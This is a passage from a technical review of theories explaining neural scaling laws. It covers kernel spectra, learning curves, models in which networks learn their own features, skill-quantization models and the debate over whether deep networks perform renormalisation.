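Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, predicted the whole learning curve, not only its slope. They treated 8,000 MNIST digits as the entire population and computed the tangent kernel of a three-layer network on them. They then used the kernel's spectrum and the labels to calculate the average error after training on a random subset of the digits. Kernel regression and a neural network both matched the calculated curve.

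Learning curves depend on the labels as well as the spectrum. In *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) found that a Gaussian kernel had similar spectra on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but very different learning curves, because the MNIST labels put much more of their weight on the first few directions. Their theory predicted both curves once it included these weights. The model of Maloney and colleagues cannot vary the weights independently of the spectrum, since its random teacher sets β equal to α.

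Bahri and colleagues tested that assumption on CIFAR-10 with four kernels, three from infinitely wide networks and one from the features of a trained ResNet. The real labels behaved like a random teacher's only for the ResNet kernel and the best-performing infinite-width kernel. For the other two, random-teacher targets gave larger exponents than the real labels did, so a theory that assumes a random teacher would overestimate how fast the loss falls.

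When Bahri and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories, the data exponent of a trained ResNet stayed the same, but adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it markedly. For the spectral theories to explain the first result, merging classes would have to leave β unchanged, and these experiments did not measure whether it does.

### Kernels before and after training

For a network that trains in its linear approximation, the kernel to measure is the one at the start of training. Bordelon and colleagues used this kernel in their ResNet test, where the predicted compute exponent was 0.05. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) extends the test to SGD with normalised steps. The theory's only inputs are the infinite-width kernel's spectrum, the target's weights, the number of parameters and the batch size. Its predicted curves closely match those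 of linearised ResNets with 1,120 to 4.1 million parameters on CIFAR-5M.

Ordinary training is different. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) compares a convolutional network with its own tangent kernels on a two-class version of CIFAR-5M:

| Learner | Measured α_D | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network before training | 0.185 | 42 times |
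| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |

The network kept its advantage at higher and lower learning rates, without momentum, and when trained to convergence. So even a perfect prediction from the initial kernel would give the wrong exponent for the trained network.

The obvious remedy is to measure the kernel after training, but that kernel already depends on the labels and on how training went. Using it to explain the loss of the same run is therefore a consistency check. A prediction has to concern something else, such as the loss of a larger network or of a new regression on the trained features. Atanasov and colleagues cite successful forecasts made with a pretrained network's tangent kernel, but these predict how regression on the trained features scales and don't explain why the original training had the exponent it did.

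In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) found that the choice of optimiser changes how the effective rank of the representations learned by GPT-style models grows with model size. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. The difference between AdamW and Dion remained after longer training had brought the models to about the same perplexity. Two models can thus have nearly the same loss but different spectra, so a theory of trained networks would also need to account for how the target is distributed across the directions each network has learned.

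### Attempts on transformers

Calculating the full tangent kernel of a language model usually takes too much compute. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a way to measure one average over it with little compute. This average, which they call the spectral position, is the mean of each direction's share of the kernel's total variance, weighted by the fraction of the current error along that direction. Suppose a kernel has two directions that hold 90% and 10% of the variance. If 80% of the error lies along the first, the spectral position is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Once the network has learned the first direction, the spectral position is 0.10.

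This average equals the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, divided by the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs and by the kernel's total variance. Both divisors are easy to compute, and measuring the average less than doubles the computation needed for training.

In Llama 2 models trained on simple stories and on the pixels of CIFAR-5M images, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. Small models levelled off early, while larger ones kept falling. This fits the account in which a learner learns directions in order of size, largest first, and more parameters let it get further down the list. But the list itself changes, and Nikolaou and colleagues interpret occasional sudden drops in the spectral position as reorganisations of the kernel. The spectral position is also a single average, which does not determine α and β,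 so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not predict an exponent.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, offer a closed formula for the data exponent and apply it to transformers, including ones that learn features. The formula is 2s/(2s + 1/b), where s measures the smoothness of the target and b the steepness of the spectrum. As printed, the spectrum falls as k^(−1/b) with b above 1. That is too slow for the total variance to be finite, and it contradicts a later step in the derivation. The formula does follow if the spectrum falls as k^(−b). Then b = 1 + α, the target exponent is β = 2s(1 + α), and the formula becomes

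α_D = β/(1 + β).

This is the known rate for regression on noisy targets with a well-chosen ridge. The spectrum no longer appears in it. A steeper spectrum helps in Bi and Calhoun's version only because they hold s fixed, which makes β rise with α. For transformers, they assume that the kernel has a power-law tail and that training keeps its exponent within fixed bounds. They test the effects of representation changes and correlated samples only on synthetic data, so they have not yet tested the formula against a measured transformer spectrum.

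Spectral theories usually assume that a network learns directions in order of importance, but *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) points out that a real network may skip an important direction and learn many later ones. If the unbroken run of learned directions, counted from the most important, grows as N^ρ, the size exponent can lie anywhere between ρβ and the smaller of β and ρ(1 + β). For β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, the range is 0.15 to 0.40.

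Wang proposes measuring how quickly two learning systems acquire the directions that matter for each of two tasks, with the tasks chosen so that one system is faster on the first and the other is faster on the second. The order of the two systems' scaling exponents should then also reverse between the tasks. This test would be hard to pass by accident, but Wang does not run it.

### Are the two exponents equal?

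With a random teacher, the exactly solved random feature model predicts α_N = α_D. The fits to language models fall on both sides of equality:

| Fit | α_N | α_D | α_N/α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, joint formula | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.74 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Replication of Hoffmann's fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

The last two rows describe the same set of training runs but differ on which exponent is larger, so those runs cannot establish whether the two exponents are equal. The even split of compute between parameters and data cannot establish this either, because moderately different exponents also give a split close to one half (Sous and Winer, 2026, *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*).

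Language models are a poor place to test this equality because they usually see each token once, and for one-pass training the linear theory instead predicts α_N = (1 + α)α_D. Bahri and colleagues ran a fairer test using features from EfficientNet-B5, an image network trained on ImageNet. They fitted linear classifiers to CIFAR-10 on random subsets of the features and images. The loss depended on the number of features in the same way as on the number of images, whether the ridge was small or tuned. The symmetry between N and D thus holds for real labels and learned features, as long as the features are frozen.

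When the features can change, similar exponents need not have a common cause. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that model size and data have similar exponents but opposite effects on the tangent kernel, whose effective rank falls as models grow. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, small transformers learned from progressively simplified English text. The size exponent changed steadily with the text's complexity while the data exponent stayed near 0.5, so the two cannot be equal at every level of complexity.

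### Rare features and two exponents

Sous and Winer drop the random feature model's assumption that every latent direction is active in every example, and obtain two exponents. In their sparse version, direction j is active with probability j^−(1+α₁) and zero otherwise. When active, it has size j^(−(1+α₂)/2) and a random sign. An example from text would be a rare medical term that is very informative when it appears.

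The variance of direction j is the probability times the squared size, or j^−(2+α₁+α₂), so the spectrum exponent is α = 1 + α₁ + α₂. With plentiful data and N features, the learner captures about N directions, and the loss is the total variance of the remaining directions, which gives α_N = α, as before.

When data are scarce, the learner can't learn a direction that it has never seen. In D examples, direction j appears about D · j^−(1+α₁) times. For positive α₁, this number drops below one at

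j ≈ D^(1/(1+α₁)).

With α₁ = 0.5, 10,000 examples reveal about 460 directions, and ten times as many examples reveal only about 2,150. Summing the variances of the unseen directions gives

α_D = α/(1 + α₁).

If α₁ is zero or negative, D examples reveal roughly D or more directions, and the two exponents are equal again. At α₁ = −1 every direction is always active, as in the model of Maloney and colleagues. At α₂ = −1 all active features have the same size, and the formula becomes α_D = α/(1 + α), the relation in Brill's percolation model. The sparse model connects these two theories, which differ on how much a learner can gain from one example.

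It also shows a limit of the testing procedure, because a sparse dataset and a Gaussian one can have exactly the same covariance matrix and target but different data exponents. The usual result that non-Gaussian data behave like Gaussian data with the same covariance fails here, so testing also requires measuring how often each feature occurs.

Hoffmann's exponents would require α₁ = 0.21 and α₂ = −0.87, which means features of nearly equal size whose frequency falls a little faster than 1/j. That is plausible for language, but two free constants can fit many pairs of exponents. No positive α₁ can reproduce the replication's values, in which α_D is larger than α_N. Slow training also makes α_D smaller than α_N, so even a reliable gap in that direction would have two possible explanations. In Sous and Winer's own checks, a nonlinear two-layer network shows the same asymmetry on sparse data.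 They caution that training with only a few passes over the data may hide the effect.

### Why exponents are hard to measure

The irreducible loss causes the largest errors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that leaving it out of the fit can reduce the fitted exponent by more than half. This happens because, on logarithmic axes, the slope of the whole loss is the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. In Hoffmann's formula, only 0.25 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is reducible, so a straight line through the whole loss near that point would have about an eighth of the true slope.

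Fitting the floor avoids this bias but makes the exponent uncertain. For example, if the reducible loss starts at 0.3 and falls with exponent 0.3 while the model grows tenfold, a curve with exponent 0.4 and a floor 0.05 higher can pass through both endpoints and differ by only about 0.004 in between. Yet halving the reducible loss takes a model ten times larger with an exponent of 0.3, and less than six times larger with 0.4.

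The measured exponent also depends on how researchers define model size, N. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and some researchers leave these parameters out of N. A two-layer transformer with 50,000 tokens and 512 numbers per token has about 26 million embedding parameters and 6 million others. Doubling its width multiplies the others by four but the total by only 2.4, so the same improvement in loss gives an exponent 1.6 times larger when N includes the embeddings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reproduces the main disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams in two-layer transformers by changing whether N includes the embeddings.

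Fitting a scaling law also requires the best loss attainable at each size, but researchers can try only a limited number of training settings. If poor tuning raises the reducible loss of the largest models by 10%, an exponent fitted over a hundredfold range of sizes drops by about 0.02, so an exponent of 0.1 would appear as 0.08.

The evidence for the power-law form itself is stronger. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that power laws in the amount of data fitted with 50 to 100 times less squared error than exponential curves. Power laws in model size also did much better than exponentials, with one exception. But each curve was fitted separately, at a fixed model size N or dataset size D. Hoffmann's formula, which uses the same exponents for every curve, often fitted significantly worse, so there may be no single pair of exponents for a theory to predict.

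The spectrum is also hard to measure over a wide enough range. The theory's exponents describe the far tail, but at small sample sizes the error depends mainly on the directions with the largest eigenvalues, as *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* shows for kernels derived from neurons. The kernel matrix for 100,000 examples already has ten billion entries. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so a prediction for them would have to extrapolate the measured spectrum far beyond the directions anyone can compute.

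### Looking for the end of the power law

Maloney and colleagues predict that the power law ends abruptly when the model and dataset sizes exceed the latent dimension M. None of the experiments described here shows this. Small models level off in *Spectral Reach*, but this is a different effect, since larger models trained on the same data continue to improve. OpenAI's reported loss on its own code does not level off, but successive models may differ in more than size.

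An approaching end would be hard to notice in ordinary text, because a fit with a free floor absorbs it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trains transformers on text sampled from smaller language models, whose probabilities are known, so one can calculate the true irreducible loss and compare it with the fitted floor. A fitted floor clearly below the true one would suggest a finite M, provided the power law fits well over a long range.

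## Models in which the network learns its own features

Frozen-feature theories hold the kernel fixed throughout training. In an ordinary network, training changes the early layers and therefore the kernel, so a direction that was weak in the initial kernel can become strong.

### Where frozen kernels fall short

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a data exponent of 0.307 for a convolutional network, well above the 0.185 and 0.213 of its initial kernels. The researchers also trained the network on 16,000 images, extracted its tangent kernel and used this kernel for regression on samples of increasing size, which gave an exponent of only 0.103. A kernel extracted after training on 64,000 images gave lower errors but an exponent of 0.097. Pretraining on a fixed sample thus gave the kernel a lower starting error without improving its exponent.

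When the kernel was instead extracted from a network trained on n images and fitted to the same n images, its error was nearly the same as the network's for every n. The network's exponent therefore comes from features that keep improving as the data grow, and no single kernel can reproduce it. The features also kept improving during training. The error of regression with the current kernel changed little for about 140 batches, then fell steadily on logarithmic axes, although earlier work had suggested that the kernel settles after a few passes through the data.

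These networks were initialized at the scale for which an infinitely wide network is exactly a kernel method. Yet networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so practical widths are far from that limit. In a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 training images, the network's error eventually rose towards the kernel's as it was widened to 4,096 channels.

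### A linear network with two trainable layers

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the random feature model just enough to let its features change. The prediction is

f(x) = (1/N) w · Aψ(x),

where ψ(x) lists the features of the infinitely wide network at the start of training, one per principal direction, A is a random matrix with N rows, and w holds the N output weights. If A stays frozen, this is the random feature model. Here, gradient descent changes both w and A.

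If A could change freely, even a model with N = 1 could fit the whole target, and there would be no scaling law in N. Bordelon and colleagues therefore restrict the updates so that the features remain combinations of the N starting features. Training can strengthen or weaken these features but cannot create new ones.

Whether feature learning improves the exponent depends on how large the weights have to become. To fit the target's component y_k along a direction with variance λ_k, the model needs a coefficient of size y_k/√λ_k. The sum of the squared coefficients over the first k* directions is

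S = Σ y_k²/λ_k ∝ Σ k^(α−β).

If β > 1 + α, this sum stays finite, and the target is called easy. If β < 1 + α, the sum grows as k*^(1+α−β), and the target is called hard. Bordelon and colleagues regard hard targets as more typical of real datasets.

The slope for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so larger weights make both layers learn faster. With an easy target the weights stop growing, and the speed-up is at most a constant factor. With a hard target they never stop growing. A rough calculation gives the new exponent. The two layers together must produce coefficients of total size √S, and if they share the growth equally, the kernel grows in proportion to √S. Direction k* is learned when its variance, multiplied by this growth and by the time, reaches about 1:

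k*^−(1+α) · k*^((1+α−β)/2) · t ≈ 1, so t ∝ k*^((1+α+β)/2).

The remaining loss is k*^(−β), which gives

L(t) ∝ t^(−2β/(1+α+β)) for hard targets,

compared with t^(−β/(1+α)) for frozen features. The improvement approaches a doubling of the exponent as β tends to 0 and vanishes at β = 1 + α. For α = 1:

| Target exponent β | Time exponent, frozen features | Time exponent, learned features | Training needed to halve the loss |
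|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.140 | 10,000 times → 140 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 16 times → 5.7 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 times → 2.8 times |
| 2 (boundary) | 1 | 1 | 2 times → 2 times |

The size exponent of a hard target is still β, because N starting features can represent only about N directions. Faster training therefore shifts the best use of compute towards larger models, with

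N ∝ C^(2/(3+α+β)), L ∝ C^(−2β/(3+α+β)).

For the CIFAR-5M values of α = 1 and β = 0.15, the best N grows as C^0.48 instead of C^0.33, and the compute exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.072. Halving the loss then takes about 15,000 times as much compute, rather than a million times as much.

In one-pass training with frozen features, α_D can't exceed α_N. The new formula for learned features removes this constraint, because it gives a ratio α_N/α_D of (1+α+β)/2, which is below 1 whenever α + β < 1. The replication's estimates for language models, α_N = 0.35 and α_D = 0.37, would correspond to α of about 0.54. This makes the theory more compatible with the data but harder to refute, since it now allows either exponent to be the larger one.

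Bordelon and colleagues tested the time exponent on nonlinear networks. They trained four-layer networks to fit functions on a circle and varied both the target and the activation function, which sets the kernel's spectrum. The measured slopes agreed closely with the formula, and feature learning did not raise the exponent for easy targets. On a million generated images of handwritten digits, the initial kernel implied an exponent of 0.30 with frozen features and 0.46 with learned ones, and the trained network followed the higher value. This is a grade 3 success for a network that learns features.

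The residual networks on CIFAR-5M followed the predicted exponent at first but later improved faster. This may be because real networks create features outside the span of their initial ones, which cannot happen in the model. In a four-layer transformer trained on web text, strong feature learning roughly doubled the time exponent, though agreement with the theory was best early in training. This test is weaker than the one on digits because the exponent for frozen features came from a fitted loss curve instead of a measured spectrum. The theory also assumes squared error and plain SGD, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy and Adam.

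The gain applies to training time with fresh examples, so it does not directly explain the better data exponent of the convolutional network, which was trained with repeated passes through finite datasets.

### Diagonal and quadratic networks

A network that learns its own features can also produce a power law from data that have no power-law spectrum. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* for two kinds of network whose d inputs are independent and have equal variance. A random feature model has no useful scaling law on such data. In their setup, the power law is in the target, whose squared weights fall as k^−(1+β), and the training labels are noisy.

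The diagonal network multiplies each input by two trainable weights, so its prediction is proportional to Σ a_i w_i x_i. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on a_i² + w_i². For a given product θ_i = a_i w_i, the penalty is smallest when the two weights have equal size, and it then equals 2|θ_i|. Regression with this penalty is called the lasso, and unlike ridge regression, it sets many small weights exactly to zero. The network therefore uses only a few of its inputs.

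The quadratic network adds up the squares of many weighted sums of the inputs. Its prediction depends on the weights only through a d × d matrix, and weight decay removes small eigenvalues of this matrix just as it removes small weights in the diagonal network. Because the matrix has about d²/2 independent entries, the quadratic network needs about d times as many examples as the diagonal network. Both networks follow nearly the same laws in terms of an effective sample size D_eff, which is D for the diagonal network and D/d for the quadratic one.

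Their main exponent has a simple explanation. Label noise blurs each target weight by an amount whose square is about 1/D_eff, so the network can recognise only weights with k^−(1+β) above 1/D_eff. There are about K = D_eff^(1/(1+β)) of these, and the loss from the rest is

K^(−β) = D_eff^(−β/(1+β)).

Kernel regression with a tuned ridge has the same scaling exponent as diagonal and quadratic networks on noisy targets, but only when the target's large components lie along directions of large variance. The networks learn these components whether or not they lie along such directions.

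The full phase diagram describes how the loss changes with the amount of data and the strength of weight decay. In the quadratic network, each phase has a characteristic spectrum of trained weights:

| Weight decay | As the data grow, the loss | Eigenvalues of the trained matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | stays flat | many zeros and a negligible remainder |
| | falls as D_eff^(−β/(1+β)) | a few large outliers above a bulk of small values |
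| | rises to a peak near D_eff = d | outliers, with a bulk that dominates the error |
| | falls as d/D_eff | more outliers, and finally a power-law tail |
| Strong | stays flat | all zero |
| | falls as D_eff^(−2β/(1+β)) | a few outliers, the rest zero |
| | falls as D_eff^(−2) | a power-law tail, shifted downwards |
| | falls as d/D_eff | a power-law tail |

The bulk consists of noise that the network has fitted, and the outliers are features that it has learned with some error. Target features hidden beneath the bulk remain unlearned. Defilippis and colleagues show that the loss is the sum of these three contributions. The best weight decay cuts off the bulk while keeping as many outliers as possible. This removes the peak and gives the best exponents that any method can achieve on this problem.

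The spectra may explain why, as Martin and coworkers observed, networks that generalise well often have weight matrices with power-law tails. In the quadratic network, such a tail appears once there are enough data to reveal the target's power law. But under strong weight decay, the tail appears while the loss is still well above the best achievable value, so it does not guarantee good training.

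The proof requires D_eff to grow in proportion to d and the weight decay to stay fixed. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the same equations hold more widely, and networks with 100 to 800 inputs matched them closely. They analyse the minimum of the loss, not the training that leads to it, and only in networks at least as wide as the input, so the theory gives no exponent for compute or model size. A two-layer network trained on structureless inputs, with a target of the same form as the network, also differs greatly from a transformer trained on text.

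### Power laws as sums of sudden steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which is either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list. Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, that skill k is needed with probability p_k ∝ k^−(1+a), and that the network learns the most frequent skills first. If learning a skill removes the same amount of loss wherever that skill is needed, then the reducible loss after n skills is proportional to

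p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ ∫ k^−(1+a) dk from n to ∞ = n^(−a)/a.

For a = 1, a network that has learned the first 10 skills lacks the skill required for 5.8% of predictions, and one that has learned the first 100 lacks it for 0.6%. The network learns each skill suddenly, but the sum over many skills is smooth.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters and that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. These assumptions give the same exponents as Brill's percolation model, α_N = a and α_D = a/(1+a). Unlike Michaud and colleagues, Brill derives the skill frequencies and expects networks to learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

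To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 puzzles. Some of the input bits indicate which puzzle to solve, and the answer is whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. With puzzle frequencies set by a = 0.4, two-layer networks learned individual puzzles abruptly while their average loss followed a power law. The exponents did not fully match the theory. The loss fell with training steps with an exponent of 0.45, against a predicted 0.29, because rare puzzles took less extra time to learn than expected.

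The evidence from language models is weaker. Across six models from the open Pythia family, the loss fell with model size as a power law with exponent 0.083, which implies skill frequencies proportional to k^(−1.083). Michaud and colleagues estimated the frequencies by grouping 10,000 tokens by the similarity of the smallest model's gradients. The group sizes fell as about k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. This is compatible with the prediction but hardly tests it, because halving the reducible loss would take 18 times the parameters with a loss exponent of 0.24 and about 4,000 times with 0.083. The same method gave an exponent of about 1.1 on the puzzle task, where the true value was 1.4.

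On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens need several skills, but acknowledge that a smooth process may be a simpler explanation. They also note that skills may depend on one another, and hierarchical models of language build in such dependence.

### Solvable versions of the steps

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, explain why a skill in the puzzle task appears suddenly. Their model gives each skill a ready-made function and multiplies it by two trainable weights. While both weights are small, each slows the other's growth. As they grow, learning accelerates, and then it levels off when their product reaches the right value. The learned share of skill k is

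1/(1 + B e^(−c p_k t)),

where c depends on the learning rate and the target's scale, and B is large when the starting weights are small. This is an S-shaped curve whose midpoint comes at a time proportional to 1/p_k, or k^(1+a).

The resulting exponents are a for model size, a/(1+a) for data and for training time, and a/(2+a) for compute. The size, time and compute exponents are the same as in the frozen-feature model with α = β = a. One therefore can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether the network learned in sudden steps or gradually, and has to look at individual skills instead.

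Nam and colleagues tested the model against a two-layer network learning five puzzles. They first trained a network on a single puzzle and measured how much more slowly it learned than the model, how many examples it needed (about 800) and how many hidden neurons it needed (about 4). With these numbers fixed, the model predicted when the network would learn each of the five puzzles as training time, data or width increased. In a transformer, the learning times also grew as k^(1+a). These are predictions about trained networks, but they rely on a task that specifies the separate skills and their frequencies, and nobody has a comparable list for English text.

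The threshold of 800 examples was measured, but *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) estimates such thresholds theoretically, from the probability that a network with random weights resembles the target by chance. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to minus the logarithm of that probability. To estimate the probability, the paper compares a few ways neurons could represent a feature, such as a small number specialising in it or all of them shifting slightly towards it. This heuristic works for three-layer networks and single attention heads, which exact theories rarely cover. It predicts how the threshold depends on width and input size, but not how the loss falls beyond the threshold.

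Other solvable models replace ready-made skills with the neurons of a teacher network, whose directions a student network has to learn. Defilippis and colleagues describe one such model, studied by Ren and coworkers, in which both networks have two layers. The teacher's neurons point in perpendicular directions, and their output weights fall as a power law. Ben Arous and coworkers study a similar setting with quadratic activations. Both analyses assume noiseless targets and no weight decay.

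Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, argue that many architectures behave alike near the start of training. A layer is usually a sum over interchangeable units, and each unit's contribution to the output begins with products of two weights. For a hidden neuron with small weights, for instance, v·tanh(u·x) ≈ v(u·x). Collecting the weights in a matrix W, they obtain

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Tr[WWᵀA(x)],

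where f_0 is the output at zero weights and the matrix A(x) contains all the details of the architecture. In solvable cases, the strength z_k of each learned feature obeys

dz_k/dt = r_k z_k − C_k z_k²,

an equation that ecologists use for a population with limited food. If the features start at a small size ε, feature k appears at about t = ln(1/ε)/r_k. For growth rates of 1 and 0.5, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 widens the gap between two features from 4.6 to 13.8 units of time, while each step takes as long as before. With many features the steps merge. If r_k ∝ k^(−s) and the features' contributions to the loss fall as k^−(1+β), the loss falls as t^(−β/s).

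Ziyin and colleagues confirmed this exponent in a network with specially constructed wave features. In the present notation it is 2β/(2+α+β), which is smaller than Bordelon's 2β/(1+α+β) because each feature here has to grow from almost nothing, whereas in Bordelon's model growth in the weights speeds up every direction at once. If the formula carried over to the residual networks on CIFAR-5M, it would give 0.095. Bordelon's formula gives 0.140, which those networks matched at first and later exceeded. An ordinary network trained on the raw input to the wave task showed no power law, so the quadratic form does not produce a power law without a suitable spectrum.

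The approximation closely tracked small perceptrons, convolutional networks and attention layers when their initial weights had a scale of 0.01, but failed when the scale was 0.2. It describes scaling with training time only. Beyond a width set by the rank of the data, a layer is exactly equivalent to a narrower one, so the theory gives no scaling law that continues indefinitely with width. Its account of attention is also incomplete. The query and key weights, which determine the tokens a head attends to, enter only through products of four weights, so at quadratic order a standard attention head averages over all the tokens in its context.

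## The claim that deep networks carry out renormalisation

The spectral theories start from a power law in the data or the task and derive its effect on the loss. Renormalisation, applied to a magnet at its critical temperature, yields the exponents themselves. A network that recognises objects seems to perform something like coarse-graining, since its later layers respond to larger and more abstract features than its first. If this were renormalisation, one might hope to calculate scaling exponents from it.

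### Mehta and Schwab's mapping

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) compares a renormalisation method devised by the physicist Leo Kadanoff with a network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Both use hidden spins h to describe visible spins v, each of which is up or down.

In physics, the visible spins have an energy H(v), and each configuration occurs with probability e^(−H(v))/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−H(v)) over all configurations. Kadanoff's method couples a smaller number of hidden spins to the visible ones through an adjustable function T(v, h), then sums over the visible spins:

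e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v)).

H′, the energy of the hidden spins alone, is the coarse-grained description. One adjusts T so that the free energy, −ln Z, changes as little as possible. The hidden spins then become the visible spins of the next round.

A restricted Boltzmann machine gives each joint configuration an energy

E(v, h) = Σ b_j h_j + Σ v_i w_ij h_j + Σ c_i v_i

and a probability proportional to e^(−E). Training adjusts b, w and c until the machine's visible spins are distributed like the data, which could be black-and-white images with one spin per pixel. To build a deep network, one stacks such machines and trains each on the hidden spins of the one below.

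The mapping is a single equation, T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h), where H(v) now describes the data. Inserting it into Kadanoff's sum cancels H(v) and leaves Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)), which is the machine's own distribution of hidden spins before normalisation. The coarse-grained energy in one method is therefore the energy of the hidden layer in the other. The renormalisation is exact if

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v.

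In that case e^T is the probability of the hidden spins given the visible ones, and the machine reproduces the data's distribution perfectly.

As Mehta and Schwab note, the equation does not depend on the form of E, so it applies to any Boltzmann machine, trained or not. What it leaves open is whether training picks a T that a physicist would choose. The two methods use different criteria, since Kadanoff's compares free energies, while training minimises the relative entropy between the data's distribution and the machine's. (Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero only if p and q are identical.)

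Mehta and Schwab gave two demonstrations with the Ising model. The first uses a chain of spins in which neighbours have coupling J. Summing over every second spin leaves a shorter chain with a coupling J′ that satisfies tanh J′ = tanh² J. Starting from J = 1, four rounds give couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, so the remaining spins become nearly independent. One can draw the surviving spins of each round as a layer of a network, but the weights come from the known recursion, not from training. The hidden layer also carries no information about the half of the visible spins it is not connected to.

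In the second demonstration, Mehta and Schwab trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising model slightly above its critical temperature. Each hidden spin came to depend on a compact block of visible spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's picture. Nothing in the network's design specified which spins were neighbours. The network could roughly reconstruct the large-scale pattern of a sample from the 25 spins in the top layer.

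This is suggestive but weak evidence for renormalisation. Nearby spins in a magnet are correlated, and a training penalty pushed most weights to zero, so local blocks compress these data efficiently whether or not the result is a renormalisation step. Mehta and Schwab did not track the couplings through the trained layers or calculate a critical exponent from them.

### The dispute over exactness

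Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that a transformation can preserve the free energy without learning the data's distribution. In a small case of their construction, one visible spin is up or down with equal probability, with H = 0 in both states, so Z = 2. The machine adds a hidden spin that is not connected to the visible one, and its E is set so that e^(−E) is 3/4 whenever the visible spin is up and 1/4 whenever it is down. Summed over the four joint configurations, e^(−E) is 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but the machine puts the visible spin up three quarters of the time instead of half.

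Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreeing that preserving the free energy is not enough and denying that they had claimed otherwise. Their condition for exactness is stronger, since it requires Σ_h e^T to equal 1 for every spin state. In the example, the sum is 3/2 for an up spin and 1/2 for a down spin, so the average is 1 and the free energy is preserved, but the condition is not met. They attributed the misunderstanding partly to a typographical error in the original paper, where an "if and only if" sign should have been a one-way implication.

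Lin and colleagues answered that a transformation can meet the stronger condition without being renormalisation, because any two systems that do not interact satisfy it. The transformation could then be exact in Mehta and Schwab's sense even if the hidden spins contained no information about the visible ones. They objected more broadly that renormalisation always involves choosing what to preserve, such as the magnetisation, while training a network on unlabelled data does not specify this. They also require the coarse-grained energy to have the same form as the original.

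Schwab and Mehta are right that the counterexample does not refute their mapping, but the mapping is too permissive to support the larger claim. It is an algebraic identity that holds whether or not the hidden spins are useful, so it cannot explain why deep networks learn well. It also provides no fixed point from which to calculate exponents.

Experiments also cast doubt on the claim. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) compares one trained layer with one renormalisation step on Ising data and finds similar patterns in some correlations but important differences in others. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017), Koch-Janusz and Ringel found a clearer failure in the dimer model, which consists of all the ways to cover a grid with dominoes. The model's large-scale behaviour depends on quantities that resemble electric fields. Boltzmann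 machines trained in the standard way learned patterns unrelated to these quantities, so Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that such machines do not generally perform renormalisation.

### What could play the role of scale

On a grid of spins, scale means distance. If each step rescales lengths by a factor b, a small deviation from the fixed point is multiplied by b^y, and the critical exponents follow from y. Without the rescaling, the couplings before and after the step can't be compared, so y can't be measured. Any proposal to apply renormalisation to neural networks therefore needs a replacement for distance and a way to rescale it.

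Koch-Janusz and Ringel kept the notion of spatial distance and used neural networks to find the best coarse-graining. Their algorithm takes a small block of spins and chooses hidden spins that have as much mutual information as possible with the distant surroundings. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A buffer zone between the block and its surroundings filters out purely local correlations. For a block of four Ising spins and a single hidden spin, the algorithm recovered Kadanoff's rule, in which the hidden spin follows the average of the four. In the dimer model, it found the electric fields and ignored extra spins that the researchers had added as noise.

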